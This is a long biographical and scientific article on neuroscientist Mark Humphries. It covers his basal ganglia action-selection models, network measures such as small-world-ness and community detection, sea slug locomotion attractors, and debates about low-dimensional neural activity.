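# Mark Humphries: computational neuroscientist and writer on the brain

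## Sheffield from 1998: training and models of the basal ganglia

Mark Humphries holds the Chair in Computational Neuroscience at the University of Nottingham. His laboratory studies how neurons collectively carry information about the past, present and future, and how that information guides behaviour. He also writes about the brain for general readers, mainly in The Spike, a publication he founded on Medium in 2016, and in a 2021 book of the same name. According to his profile page in The Transmitter, he completed a PhD and postdoctoral research at the University of Sheffield, then held a three-year fellowship at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, followed by a senior fellowship from the UK's Medical Research Council at the University of Manchester. At Sheffield he mainly studied the basal ganglia, a group of linked nuclei (clusters of neurons) beneath the cortex that many neuroscientists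 think are vital to choosing actions.

### Neurons, spikes and models of circuits

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, often thousands of them. Each signal raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases a chemical such as glutamate or GABA. Glutamate makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation), while GABA makes it less likely to fire (inhibition).

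A computational model of a brain circuit replaces the cells with equations, so that a computer can calculate what follows from a given pattern of wiring. The modeller has to decide how much biology to leave out, and Humphries has built both spiking models and simpler population models. In a spiking model, every neuron has its own equation. The neuron's voltage leaks back towards rest, inputs raise or lower it, and when it reaches a threshold the program records a spike and resets it. A population model leaves out individual spikes and uses one number for the average activity of a group of neurons. That number drifts towards whatever input the group is receiving. Population models are much easier to analyse mathematically, but spiking models can be compared directly with recordings from single cells.

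### The PhD and the problem it started from

On the first day of Humphries's PhD, in October 1998, his supervisor Kevin Gurney handed him a 51-page technical report, "Analysis and simulation of a model of the basal ganglia", and told him to read all of it. Humphries and Gurney tell this story in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (2021), a retrospective on the model that grew out of the report. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave had outlined the model at a conference in Sweden a month before Humphries started, in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device* (1998), and they published it in full as a pair of papers in 2001. It is usually called the GPR model, after their initials. Humphries helped to extend it, and ModelDB, a public archive of model code, credits him with implementing the version there.

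He finished in 2002 with the thesis *The Basal Ganglia and Action: A Computational Study at Multiple Levels of Abstraction*. (Neurotree, an online academic genealogy, lists the same year and supervisor but words the title slightly differently.) He then stayed at Sheffield as a postdoctoral researcher.

The basal ganglia were an obvious subject for a modeller because researchers had a lot of data on them but could make little sense of it. The largest nucleus, the striatum, receives signals from across the cortex. In Parkinson's disease the striatum loses its supply of the chemical dopamine, and patients become stiff, slow and shaky. In Huntington's disease the striatum's output neurons die, and patients' limbs move uncontrollably. Yet damage to the basal ganglia does not abolish movement. Humphries and Gurney recall that by the late 1990s many researchers had settled on the idea that these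 nuclei select movements but do not initiate them.

They also had a rough idea of how this worked. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire constantly, at around 60 spikes per second in primates, and inhibit every neuron they reach. To permit an action, the basal ganglia would switch off that inhibition for the neurons that drive the action and leave it on everywhere else, a mechanism called disinhibition. This idea didn't explain how the circuit settles a competition between actions, or how it changes from one action to another.

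### How the GPR model works

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave began by treating each available action as a channel made up of a small group of neurons in each nucleus of the basal ganglia. The strength of a channel's input is the action's salience, a single number for how urgent the action is at that moment. To select the most urgent action, the basal ganglia must turn the largest input into the smallest output, because a low output releases an action.

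The output nuclei receive two sets of connections. Neurons in the striatum send focused inhibition, each channel to its own counterpart. The subthalamic nucleus, a tiny structure that also receives input from the cortex, sends diffuse excitation to all channels. A salient action therefore lowers the output of its own channel and raises the output of the others. Engineers of neural networks call this arrangement off-centre, on-surround. The channel with the most inhibition relative to excitation falls quiet, and its action goes ahead.

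The striatum also tends to filter out weakly supported requests, because most of its projection neurons stay inactive until a lot of input arrives at once.

The same wiring also switches between actions. When a more salient action becomes available, its input drives the subthalamic nucleus harder, which raises the output of every channel and cancels the current selection. Meanwhile, the new action's striatal neurons lower the output of its channel.

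Dopamine affects this competition through striatal neurons, which carry one of two main types of dopamine receptor. Those with D1 receptors inhibit the output nuclei directly, and in the model dopamine makes them more responsive. Those with D2 receptors inhibit the external part of the globus pallidus, which inhibits both the subthalamic nucleus and the output nuclei. Dopamine makes these D2 neurons less responsive. Losing dopamine therefore weakens the signal that releases an action and strengthens a signal that keeps the output nuclei firing, which fits the difficulty people with Parkinson's have in starting a movement.

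Researchers usually called the D1 and D2 routes the direct and indirect pathways. In *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I*, Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001) instead divided the circuit into a selection pathway and a control pathway, which runs through the globus pallidus and regulates the selection pathway. Control is needed because the excitation from the subthalamic nucleus is diffuse. The more actions compete, the more input the nucleus gets, and with enough competitors it would drive all the outputs so high that no channel could fall silent. But the subthalamic nucleus also excites the globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return. This feedback reduces the excitation as competitors are added, an effect that Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave named capacity scaling.

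A toy calculation shows the parts working together. It is an illustration only and does not use the published equations. For N channels, let the total subthalamic activity be

X = (sum of all saliences) / (1 + 0.1N)

and let the output of each channel be

output = 0.3 + 0.4X − salience,

with negative results counted as zero. The 0.3 is the constant background firing, 0.4X the diffuse excitation, and the subtracted salience the focused inhibition. A channel at zero wins.

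If three actions have saliences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, X is 1.3/1.3 = 1, the outputs are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the circuit selects the first action. If the third salience then rises to 1.1, X rises to about 1.77, the outputs become roughly 0.21, 0.61 and 0, and the circuit selects the third action instead. The first action's salience has not changed, so the extra excitation alone restored its inhibition.

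The denominator represents the feedback loop. With ten inputs of 1, it keeps X at 5 instead of the plain sum of 10. The ten inputs are tied, so none wins. If one then grows, its output reaches zero at a salience of about 2.6, compared with 6.5 without feedback.

### Loops, spikes and a robot

The GPR model covered only the basal ganglia. In a real brain, their output travels through the thalamus back to the cortex, which supplies some of their input. Humphries and Gurney added this loop to the model in their 2002 paper *The role of intra-thalamic and thalamocortical circuits in action selection*. When the output nuclei release a channel in the thalamus from inhibition, the thalamus excites the matching part of the motor cortex, which strengthens the selected channel's input to the basal ganglia. Humphries and Gurney also added the thalamic reticular nucleus, a sheet of inhibitory neurons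 through which active channels in the thalamus suppress their neighbours.

The larger circuit selected actions better in five ways. The loop through the cortex allowed actions of low salience to win, and the other four improvements depended on the reticular nucleus. According to ModelDB's entry for the model, a brief surge in a rival's salience now interrupted the ongoing action only if it was large enough, and the ongoing action also continued when a closely matched competitor appeared. This persistence matters because an animal that stopped eating at every slight noise would do poorly. However, Humphries and Gurney set the inputs to these simulations by hand.

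The robot was an answer to that complaint. In *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (2006), Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, including Humphries, used the extended model to control a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 60 millimetres across with a gripper arm and eight infrared sensors that reliably detected surfaces only within 25 millimetres. They had watched hungry rats in an unfamiliar arena first keep to the walls and only later fetch food pellets and carry them to a nest corner. The robot's arena was a walled square 55 centimetres wide, with small cylinders for food and lights to mark the nests. The robot had five behaviours: seek a cylinder, pick one up, seek a wall, follow a wall and deposit a cylinder. About seven times a second, the control program calculated a salience for each behaviour from the sensor readings and two simulated drives. "Fear" faded with time in the arena, while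 "hunger" grew but fell when the robot delivered a cylinder.

The model chose effectively across a wide range of sensory and motivational conditions. When several behaviours had high salience at once, the robot's actions began to break up in ways that Prescott and colleagues compared to the behaviour of animals caught between conflicting drives. This breakdown is arguably the most interesting result, because a circuit that simply picked the behaviour with the highest salience would probably not fail that way.

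It is harder to judge how much of the success was due to the basal ganglia model. Only the selection circuit imitated the brain. Prescott and colleagues tuned the salience weights by hand and gave some behaviours a "busy signal" that boosted their own salience partway through a task. The robot had to back away from a cylinder before lowering its arm to pick it up. By then it could generally no longer detect the cylinder, and the busy signal kept it from abandoning the task, so some of its persistence was engineered. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper. They also kept simulated dopamine at a fixed, intermediate level and left out learning. The same group later varied the dopamine in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*.

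Also in 2006, Humphries, Robert Stewart and Gurney rebuilt the circuit from individual spiking neurons to test whether selection was compatible with how real basal ganglia cells fire. The network had 960 neurons, arranged in three channels with 64 neurons per channel in each of five populations. It selected actions and reproduced a range of recordings. Thibeault and Srinivasa, who were interested in low-power computer chips, provided an independent check in *Using a hybrid neuron in physiologically inspired models of the basal ganglia* (2013) by substituting a simpler equation for the neurons. The simpler equation missed some of the cells' behaviour, such as the spontaneous bursts of the subthalamic nucleus, but the network still had the right resting activity and picked the most salient input. This suggests that the network's behaviour depends mostly on its wiring.

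In 2012 Humphries and Gurney used the same spiking network to study deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers rapid pulses to the subthalamic nucleus. The treatment relieves the main movement symptoms of Parkinson's, but nobody is quite sure why. In their simulations, it excited some neurons in the output nuclei and inhibited others. They proposed that this mixture of responses helps because it balances two effects of the pulses, which make the output neurons fire more regularly and also quieten them. A later modelling paper, *Investigating irregularly patterned deep brain stimulation signal design using biophysical models*, took up that hypothesis and found that irregular pulses made the mixture vary more from one case to the next. Neurotree lists a 2018 review by Humphries, José Obeso and Jakob Dreyer of what models of the basal ganglia have taught researchers about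 Parkinson's.

### Dopamine and learning

None of this explains where saliences come from. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gives the lever a higher priority than it did before, and the standard hypothesis is that dopamine is responsible. Dopamine neurons fire a burst when a reward is better than expected and fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Those signals would change the strength of the synapses from cortex to striatum, which would change the animal's later choices. In *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity*, Gurney, Humphries and Redgrave (2015) tested whether the known biology of those synapses could produce this kind of learning. Humphries was at Manchester by then.

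The biology looked unpromising, because experiments on slices of brain tissue had shown that whether a synapse strengthens or weakens depends on which neuron fires first, whether the striatal neuron has D1 or D2 receptors, and whether dopamine is high or low. In most brain areas that modellers deal with, an input spike just before an output spike strengthens the synapse and the reverse order weakens it. In the slice data, only D2 neurons with high dopamine followed that rule.

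A further obstacle was that spike order matters over tens of milliseconds, but the reward for an action may come a second or more later. To bridge this gap, Gurney and colleagues used the eligibility trace, an idea from earlier theory. A pair of spikes leaves a temporary mark on the synapse that fades on a timescale of seconds, and the synapse changes in proportion to whatever remains of the mark while dopamine is acting. For dopamine levels between the "high" and "low" of the slice experiments, they blended the two measured rules smoothly.

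They used the network model of the basal ganglia to work out how active the D1 and D2 neurons for an action should be after learning, and again after extinction, when pressing the lever no longer brings a reward. Selection worked best when D1 neurons were more responsive than D2 neurons, as expected, but with some D2 activity rather than none. Suppression required D2 neurons to be more responsive than D1 neurons, but still worked when D1 neurons were fairly active. They then simulated single striatal neurons through a whole experiment of free choice, learning, a break, extinction and free choice again, with the dopamine signal arriving 150 milliseconds late, and found that the synaptic rules brought the neurons to those levels. During extinction the simulated D2 synapses grew stronger, which implies that the animal learns to suppress the old action rather than merely forgetting it.

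Gurney and colleagues showed only that the odd rules are compatible with learning, though that had been in real doubt. The target levels came from the group's own model, not from recordings. The slice data fixed only the direction of each synaptic change, and the researchers chose the sizes to hit the targets.

Their test on renewal is stronger because it put the trained model in a new situation. A rat that learns to press a lever in one box and stops pressing in a second will often start again when it returns to the first. Gurney and colleagues assumed that the two boxes share half of their cortical inputs. Extinction in the second box therefore left half of the first box's synapses unchanged, and the simulated action returned. It returned more strongly than when extinction and testing took place in the same box, as it does in experiments with rats.

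Weaver (2015), in *Computational Framework Explains How Animals Select Actions with Rewarding Outcomes*, a summary published alongside the paper, went further than the paper's results by concluding that the dominant picture of two competing pathways "is not true". Gurney and colleagues had called it broadly true, but more nuanced. Better experiments have since followed the slice work. Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, recorded from striatal neurons in intact rats and noted that slice studies, done without realistic reinforcement signals, had produced conflicting findings. They too found that spike pairings can strengthen or weaken these synapses, and that reinforcement determines how timing affects the change. The general scheme of the 2015 theory therefore seems fairly safe, but its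 exact table of rules is less certain.

### Known gaps, and whether usefulness is enough

Many researchers outside Sheffield have built on the GPR model. Agnès Guillot's group in France used it to control an artificial rat. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues placed a version at the centre of SPAUN, a simulated brain of 2.5 million spiking neurons, where it chooses actions in every task. Rafal Bogacz noticed that the circuit could carry out a known statistical procedure for deciding between several options as evidence accumulates. Each output then equals the negative logarithm of the probability that its option is correct, so an option at 90 per cent has an output of about 0.1 and an option at 5 per cent has one of about 3. The circuit chooses an option when its output drops below a threshold, so selection again works by disinhibition.

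The GPR model also has gaps that its builders acknowledge. It selects actions well but leaves out the dense wiring inside the striatum, which has at least twice as many types of local neuron as anatomists knew of in the late 1990s. The purpose of that wiring became a research programme in itself, and Humphries was still working on it in 2022 with a map of striatal connections. The model also treats the external globus pallidus as a single population of neurons. Researchers have since found at least two populations there, with different inputs and targets, one of which sends signals back to the striatum. Later versions of the model include these populations.

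In their retrospective, Humphries and Gurney ask what remains of a model after enough repairs of this kind. They answer that everyone knew it was flawed from the start, and they think a model should be judged by whether it is useful rather than right.

That is reasonable to say of any simplification, but it is too easy a test to pass. Their evidence is largely a list of work that built on the model, and researchers can keep using a framework for decades because it is convenient. The two people judging the model were also its first author and his former student. In *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) raise the general worry that abstract models can depart so far from the tissue that they become "hard to disprove" and then explain less than they seem to.

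The same paper describes a harder test. In monkeys, more than 80 per cent of striatal neurons send fibres to the targets of both pathways, so the neat separation of D1 and D2 routes in the GPR model cannot be right for primates. Girard and colleagues built a spiking model with that overlap and more than 10,000 striatal neurons per channel. They set its parameters from anatomy and resting activity, without assuming that the circuit selects anything, and the model still selected actions. Disrupting parts of the circuit showed that the focused inhibition and diffuse excitation central to the GPR model were instrumental in selection, as was the striatum's internal wiring, which the GPR model omits.

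This is a better defence of the 2001 model than the number of later models based on it, because the model's central mechanism could have failed here and did not. Girard is not a complete outsider, though, having worked with the GPR model in robots for years. Showing that a circuit can select actions also does not show that animals use it to do so. Girard and colleagues cite a rival proposal that the basal ganglia learn to control the vigour of movements, with one pathway increasing it and the other decreasing it. Deciding between the two accounts requires finding a case where their predictions differ and then recording from the neurons.

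## Paris and Manchester to 2018: from circuit models to recordings of many neurons

At Sheffield, Humphries had mostly started from a circuit's wiring and worked out what activity it would produce. After he left, he increasingly started from recordings of real neurons and looked for order in them. His Paris fellowship fell between April 2008, when he was still publishing from Sheffield, and September 2012, when his Medical Research Council fellowship at Manchester began. UKRI's funding record for the Manchester fellowship, *Networks of neural dynamics*, lists an award of £1,313,272 from 2 September 2012 to 30 March 2018, then a transfer worth £275,892 that ran to the end of 2020, by which time he was at Nottingham.

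### Too many neurons to compare

When Humphries applied for the Manchester fellowship, neuroscientists could already record spikes from hundreds of neurons at once, for hours at a time. They had plenty of methods for comparing two neurons but few for comparing hundreds. A recording of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, and comparing each pair doesn't show which neurons form a group, when the group is active, or whether its members fire together, in sequence or in a more complex pattern. Humphries proposed to write algorithms that would work this out automatically.

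He planned to apply the methods to recordings from three laboratories. Constance Hammond's group in Marseille was studying the striatum of developing rats, Sid Wiener's group in Paris recorded from rats learning to navigate mazes, and Rasmus Petersen's group in Manchester studied neurons that respond to whisker movements. But the fullest test of the methods before 2018 came from a separate collaboration on sea slugs, which he had begun in 2011 with a laboratory at Rosalind Franklin University in North Chicago.

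All these projects dealt with neural populations, which are groups of neurons that researchers study together. In practice, a population is often whichever neurons the researchers managed to record at the same time, so its boundaries may depend more on the recording equipment than on how the brain is organized.

Researchers describe a population of neurons at one moment by listing the firing rate of each neuron. If one neuron is firing 5 spikes a second and another 20, the state of the pair is the point (5, 20) on a graph with one axis per neuron. A graph for a hundred neurons would need a hundred axes and can't be drawn, but the mathematics is the same. As the rates change, the point moves and traces a path called a trajectory. The term "population dynamics" can mean either this movement or the study of it.

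Neurons rarely vary independently. If the second neuron always fires four times as fast as the first, every point lies on a single line, and one number gives the state of both. Dimension reduction uses such redundancy in larger populations. The standard method, principal components analysis, finds weighted sums of the neurons' activity that account for as much of the variation as possible, and researchers keep the first few.

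### From small worlds to groups of neurons

Humphries already had one tool for describing large networks from his work at Sheffield on the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem. According to *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain*, he and his colleagues tested whether models of the reticular formation formed a "small world". In a small-world network, a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, as in a regular grid, but any node can reach any other in a few steps, as in a random network.

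Under the existing definition a network either was a small world or was not. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, replaced this with a continuous measure:

S = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

C is the network's clustering, roughly the proportion of a node's neighbours that also connect to each other. L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. C_rand and L_rand are the same quantities for a random network with as many nodes and links. If a network has 10 times the clustering of its random counterpart and paths 1.2 times as long, S is 10/1.2, or about 8.3. A network counts as a small world if S is reliably above 1. A study of brain scans from 124 healthy people linked regions whose cortical thickness varied together. The resulting network had 2.36 times the clustering of a random one and paths 1.15 times as long, so S was about 2.

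The measure became popular, but it is easy to misuse. Across 27 real networks, from dolphin friendships to the internet, Humphries and Gurney found that S rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes. On their fitted curve, S is about 2 for a network of 100 nodes and about 160 for one of 10,000, so a larger S may only mean a larger network. S also depends on how the researcher defines clustering. One freshwater food web scored 1.7 under one common definition, which is above the threshold, but 0.74 under another, which is below it.

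In a dense network, where most nodes connect directly, both ratios approach 1 and S provides little information. Humphries and Gurney pointed out that the neurons within a single brain region may form such a network, which is a problem for using S in neuroscience. S also doesn't show how much each ratio contributed to its value. Three of their networks had paths only about a tenth as long as those in the random networks, which is enough to multiply S by about ten without any extra clustering.

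Small-world-ness describes a network as a whole and can't pick out the groups inside it, so Humphries turned to community detection to find them. In his 2011 paper *Spike-train communities*, he treated each neuron as a node and the similarity of two neurons' firing as the strength of the link between them. A link doesn't necessarily mean there is a synapse, because two neurons with no direct connection can fire alike if they share an input.

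The algorithm replaces every spike with a small bell-shaped bump and adds up each neuron's bumps to give a smooth activity curve. It then measures the similarity of every pair of curves and searches for the division of the neurons into groups with the highest modularity, which is the amount of linkage inside the groups minus the amount expected by chance.

Nobody has to specify the number of groups, because the algorithm chooses the division with the highest score. Suppose that neurons A, B and C all link to one another, that D, E and F do too, and that one extra link joins C to D, making seven links in total. Dividing the neurons into the two trios puts six links inside groups, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so the score is 2.5. Putting all six neurons in one group captures all seven links, but seven are also expected by chance, so the score is 0. Splitting them into the pairs AB,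 CD and EF scores only about 0.6. The two trios score highest, so the algorithm chooses two groups. If no division scores above zero, it reports that there are no groups.

The user still has to choose a timescale, which sets the width of the bumps. Another laboratory's study of spinal neurons in cats, *Single-cell and ensemble activity of lumbar intermediate and ventral horn interneurons*, tried ten widths and kept the one with the highest modularity. Smoothing also discards the precise timing of spikes, an objection that *A mathematical language for linking fine-scale structure in spikes* raises against many methods for analysing populations. In the version that Humphries used on the sea slug, the algorithm compared neurons' activity only at the same instant. Neurons that fire in a reliable sequence could therefore end up in different groups, although finding sequences had been one of the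 fellowship's aims.

### Taking apart the sea slug's locomotion circuit

When something hurts its tail, the sea slug *Aplysia* escapes with several cycles of an arching gallop and then crawls for some minutes. The rhythm comes from the pedal ganglion, a cluster of about 1,600 neurons that includes the pattern generator that produces the rhythm, the motor neurons that drive the muscles, and other neurons that adjust both. In *Modular deconstruction reveals the dynamical and physical building blocks* (2015), Bruno, Frost and Humphries asked whether this network works as one integrated circuit or as a set of separable parts. Angela Bruno and William Frost designed the experiments, Bruno did them, and Humphries developed the analysis.

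Bruno dissected out the slug's central ganglia, pinned them in a dish and stained them with a dye that absorbs light differently as a neuron's voltage changes. An array of 464 light detectors took 1,600 readings a second, and software separated the overlapping signals into the spikes of individual neurons. Electrical pulses to a tail nerve set off "fictive locomotion", the neural activity of an escape without the movement.

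The 80-second recordings from twelve preparations captured 1,145 neurons, between 57 and 125 in each. The algorithm divided them into 147 groups, or ensembles, with a median of eight neurons. Separate runs of a community-detection algorithm can disagree, so Humphries had added a consensus step to make the grouping more reliable. In 110 of the 147 ensembles, at least half the neurons lay in one continuous patch of the ganglion.

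Bruno and colleagues next sorted the ensembles by their rhythm. Sixty-three per cent were oscillators, which alternated between bursts and silence, and 19 per cent were bursters, which fired repeated bursts without regular silences. Another 3 per cent showed repeated pauses, and 15 per cent had no strong rhythm. The oscillators lay mostly towards the rear and outer side of the ganglion, and the bursters towards the front and inner side, where most of the motor neurons are.

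The team had fixed these four categories in advance, so it also used an algorithm to sort the ensembles by the statistics of their spike trains, which gave nine types. The exact number is probably not very informative, since one type accounted for 70 per cent of the ensembles and some of the others contained only two or three. The spatial separation is more convincing, because ensembles with similar firing appeared in similar places in different animals even though the algorithms had no information about where the neurons were.

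In the seven recordings with a suitable spread of oscillator ensembles, the centre of their activity travelled repeatedly around a loop on the surface of the ganglion. In further recordings, a nerve to the neck fired when the activity reached one part of the loop. Bruno and colleagues suggested that different parts of the loop recruit different muscles in turn, which would produce the wave of contraction that moves the slug forward.

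Brownstone and Stifani wrote in *Unraveling a Locomotor Network, Many Neurons at a Time* (2015), a commentary in the same issue of *Neuron*, that the techniques offered new ways to study networks of neurons. Humphries went further in Medical Xpress' *Sea slug provides new way of analyzing brain data* (2015), where he suggested that the methods could help explain how brain networks change in disease and how drugs restore them. This was a hope for later work, which the slug experiments did not address.

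The loop may have a more mundane explanation. If the ganglion contained several independent oscillators that happened to lie in a ring in the order they fired, activity would appear to travel around the ring in the same way. Bruno and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed disturbing the oscillators in the middle of an escape to see whether their activity returned to the same loop. If it did, the loop would be behaving like an attractor.

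### The spiral attractor

An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system settles into from different starting points and returns to after a small push. A ball in a bowl settles at the bottom. A pendulum clock settles into a repeating swing of the same width, even if it starts with a swing that is too wide or too narrow.

Bruno, Frost and Humphries (2017), in *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion*, set three conditions for an attractor in the pedal ganglion. The population's activity should settle quickly into a repeating loop after stimulation, reach the same loop from different starting states when stimulation is repeated, and return to that loop after a temporary disturbance.

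They triggered three bouts of fictive locomotion in each of 10 preparations, which gave 30 recordings of 125 seconds. Each captured 120 to 180 neurons, about a tenth of the network. Four to eight dimensions generally accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in a recording. That is still too many to plot, so the team looked for loops by checking whether the trajectory later returned close to each point, and how long that took. A steady rhythm produces many similar return times. Almost all the recordings had one dominant period, often of 10 to 15 seconds, although some were noisy and irregular.

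Bruno and colleagues tested whether different bouts reached the same loop by comparing the real data with versions in which they had shuffled the activity among the neurons. In 28 of 30 comparisons between bouts in the same preparation, the real loops lay closer together than the shuffled ones. Both exceptions involved the same bout, which had apparently chaotic activity.

The evidence on disturbances is weaker, because the team did not disturb the circuit deliberately but relied on 19 occasions when the activity strayed from its loop spontaneously. The activity became regular again in 17 of them and clearly returned to the same loop in 14. That fits an attractor, but the causes of these departures are unknown, and a deliberate disturbance of the kind proposed in 2015 would have been a better test.

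The spiral came from a further analysis. Around each point on the trajectory, the team fitted the equation

dP/dt = AP

where P is the position in the reduced space and A is a matrix of numbers estimated from the data. The largest eigenvalue of A has the form a + ib. If b is not zero the trajectory rotates, and if a is negative it shrinks as it goes. With a period of 10 seconds and an a of −0.02 per second, for example, each loop would be about 82 per cent of the size of the one before. Every preparation showed this combination of rotation and shrinkage, with an average period of around 10 seconds. The shrinking loops did not consistently slow down. Some sped up and others kept the same pace, as the model allows, since a and b can vary separately.

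The term "spiral attractor" is slightly confusing, because in textbook usage the attractor of a trajectory that spirals inwards is the point at the centre, not the loop. A small demonstration model in the same paper produces a spiral in another way. Its three simulated neurons inhibit each other and keep up a steady loop when their input is constant, but the loop shrinks when the input fades. The recordings therefore don't establish whether the decay comes from the ganglion's own wiring or from fading input to a steady oscillator.

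The trajectory carried information about movement, whatever its source. In three preparations, the team recorded from the nerve to the neck muscles as well. They fitted a statistical model to 40 seconds of the population's trajectory, and it successfully forecast the nerve's firing over the next 10 seconds in all nine recordings. Adding more dimensions did not improve the forecasts. The team also checked that none of the recorded neurons sent its own fibre down that nerve, because such a neuron would have made the result trivial.

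Individual neurons were much less consistent than the trajectory. Even neurons that contributed strongly to one bout could contribute less than half as much to another, and these changes did not predict how far apart the two loops were. Bruno and colleagues concluded that the low-dimensional dynamics stay the same within and between animals, while the neurons producing them vary. They took this as evidence against a rhythm driven by a few neurons that oscillate on their own. They found no stable core of such neurons, but they had recorded only from the upper surface of the ganglion.

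A later paper, *A Single Central Pattern Generator*, describes three interneurons on the opposite, lower surface, the first characterised for this locomotor wave. It favours a half-centre oscillator, in which two groups of neurons take turns by inhibiting each other, whereas Bruno and colleagues had suggested a network of neurons that excite each other. This challenges the proposed wiring more than the idea of an attractor, because mutual inhibition can also produce a stable loop, as it does in the later paper's three-neuron model.

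The isolated preparation limits what these results show about a moving slug. It has no muscles and no sensory feedback from movement, and its other ganglia may still influence the pedal ganglion. The recordings also ended about a minute and a half after stimulation, although the activity can last for many minutes. Three of the spontaneous disturbances led to a different loop, which might have been the switch from galloping to crawling, but without a body there was no way to check. Bruno and colleagues' larger hypothesis, that the spiral determines the speed, strength and duration of the gallop, therefore remained untested. They suggested testing part of it with serotonin, which prolongs the gallop when injected into intact slugs and so should also make the spiral shrink more slowly.

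## Nottingham since 2018: what the joint activity of neurons encodes

Humphries's Medical Research Council fellowship moved from Manchester to the University of Nottingham's School of Psychology on 31 March 2018. He was a professor there by January 2020, when the university's advertisement for a researcher in his laboratory closed. On his university page, he describes himself as a systems neuroscientist who uses mathematical and statistical models instead of laboratory animals. His group often analyses other laboratories' recordings, and its lab manual includes an instruction to release code with every publication.

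The advertised post was for a project on how the brain changes from one movement to another. Humphries hypothesised that the same neurons rearrange their joint activity, and planned to test this on rhythmic movements in the sea slug *Aplysia* and arm movements in monkeys. UKRI lists a Medical Research Council grant of £309,963 for this work, from January 2020 to December 2023. It also lists an Innovate UK award of £1,822,550 for GEMINI-OS, a project on data-driven neuromodulation (altering nervous system activity, for instance by electrical stimulation), which ran from December 2022 to December 2025. UKRI gives no separate figure for Humphries's laboratory.

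### Is the brain itself low-dimensional?

In the sea slug studies, dimension reduction had condensed the activity of more than a hundred neurons into a handful of shared signals. Researchers agree that this is convenient, but disagree about what the signals are. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020), a commentary published in a journal in 2021, distinguishes two views. On the weak principle, the signals are a useful summary for the scientist. On the strong principle, the brain works with the signals themselves, and individual neurons are a noisy way of producing them. A neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left would then contribute a lot to the trajectory of the shared signals that represents "left", without being specially tuned to "left" itself. The brain would still need many neurons, because neurons die, synapses fail, and no single neuron's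 spikes can trace a smooth signal accurately.

Humphries showed that counting the dimensions of neurons' joint activity can make it seem high- or low-dimensional, depending on the analysis. His main example was a recording of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, in which 128 dimensions accounted for about 86 per cent of the variance. The researchers who made the recording considered that high-dimensional, but Humphries pointed out that 128 is only about 1 per cent of the possible dimensions, so someone else could call it low.

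The true number for the mice could also be well below or well above 128. It could be lower because the researchers used a linear method, which fits flat surfaces. The surface of a curved potato crisp is two-dimensional, but a linear method needs three dimensions to contain it. The number could be higher because the recording took only two frames a second. Two neurons that fire 200 milliseconds apart can look simultaneous in a half-second frame and unrelated in a 10-millisecond one, so shorter time-steps tend to reveal more dimensions. Humphries found the same effect in his own sea slug data.

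He therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on counting. In one experiment, monkeys moved a cursor using only the activity of neurons in their motor cortex, and the experimenters changed how that activity controlled the cursor. The monkeys relearned the task faster and more accurately when the new rule used the population's existing low-dimensional patterns than when it required patterns outside them. Work on leeches came closer to showing cause and effect. Altering a neuron that contributed heavily to the separation between the low-dimensional trajectories for swimming and crawling changed which movement the nervous system produced, while altering neurons that fired very differently during the two movements did not.

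By contrast, the responses of mouse visual cortex to 2,800 natural images did not reduce to a clearly smaller number of dimensions. The strong principle also leaves a lot of biology without an obvious purpose. Simulated networks of simple, near-identical units can produce low-dimensional dynamics, yet one survey of mouse cortex found 117 classes of neuron. Some neurons that respond to whisker movements time their spikes to within tens of microseconds, and it is unclear why they would if the cortex then loses that precision in a slow collective signal.

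Humphries concluded that the brain has both low-dimensional and high-dimensional circuits. Circuits that control simple movements or track the direction of the head seem to be low-dimensional, while vision needs a much larger repertoire of activity. This is a sensible reading of mixed evidence, but it makes the strong principle harder to refute, because any high-dimensional recording can be attributed to the other kind of circuit. Humphries also questioned whether circuits can be classified separately when they all belong to one connected brain, and in a 2025 essay he doubted that neural populations exist at all.

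He proposed a test that could count against the strong principle. Researchers would keep adding neurons from the same region to the analysis to see whether the number of dimensions levels off. Current recordings are far from settling this, because the primary motor cortex of a macaque has about 50 million neurons, and even a hundredfold reduction would leave 500,000 dimensions. Even if the number were low, researchers would have to change the signals to show that the brain uses them. In an undated advertisement, *Fully-funded PhD in computational neuroscience at Nottingham*, Humphries invited students to work out which features of neural activity experimenters should alter with light to test such ideas.

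### Telling structure from noise

Another of his proposed tests compares a recording with a null model, which describes what the data would look like without low-dimensional structure. Humphries, Caballero and colleagues (2019) had developed this approach for networks in *Spectral estimation for detecting low-dimensional structure in networks using arbitrary null models*. The approach addressed a weakness in community detection, the technique Humphries had used to find groups of neurons. Community detection algorithms usually compare a network with the average of many random networks. Any single random network differs from that average, and the algorithm can mistake the difference for groups.

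The new method first subtracts the link strengths expected by chance from the real ones. It then calculates the eigenvalues of the result, each of which measures how strongly the network is organised along one dimension. To find how large an eigenvalue chance alone can produce, it generates many random networks from the null model and does the same to them. Only larger eigenvalues count as structure. If chance produces values up to 3, for example, and the real network has values of 9, 7, 5, 2 and 1, it has three meaningful dimensions. That suggests four groups, since one dimension can separate two. Finally, the method discards nodes that lie no further out along those dimensions than chance predicts.

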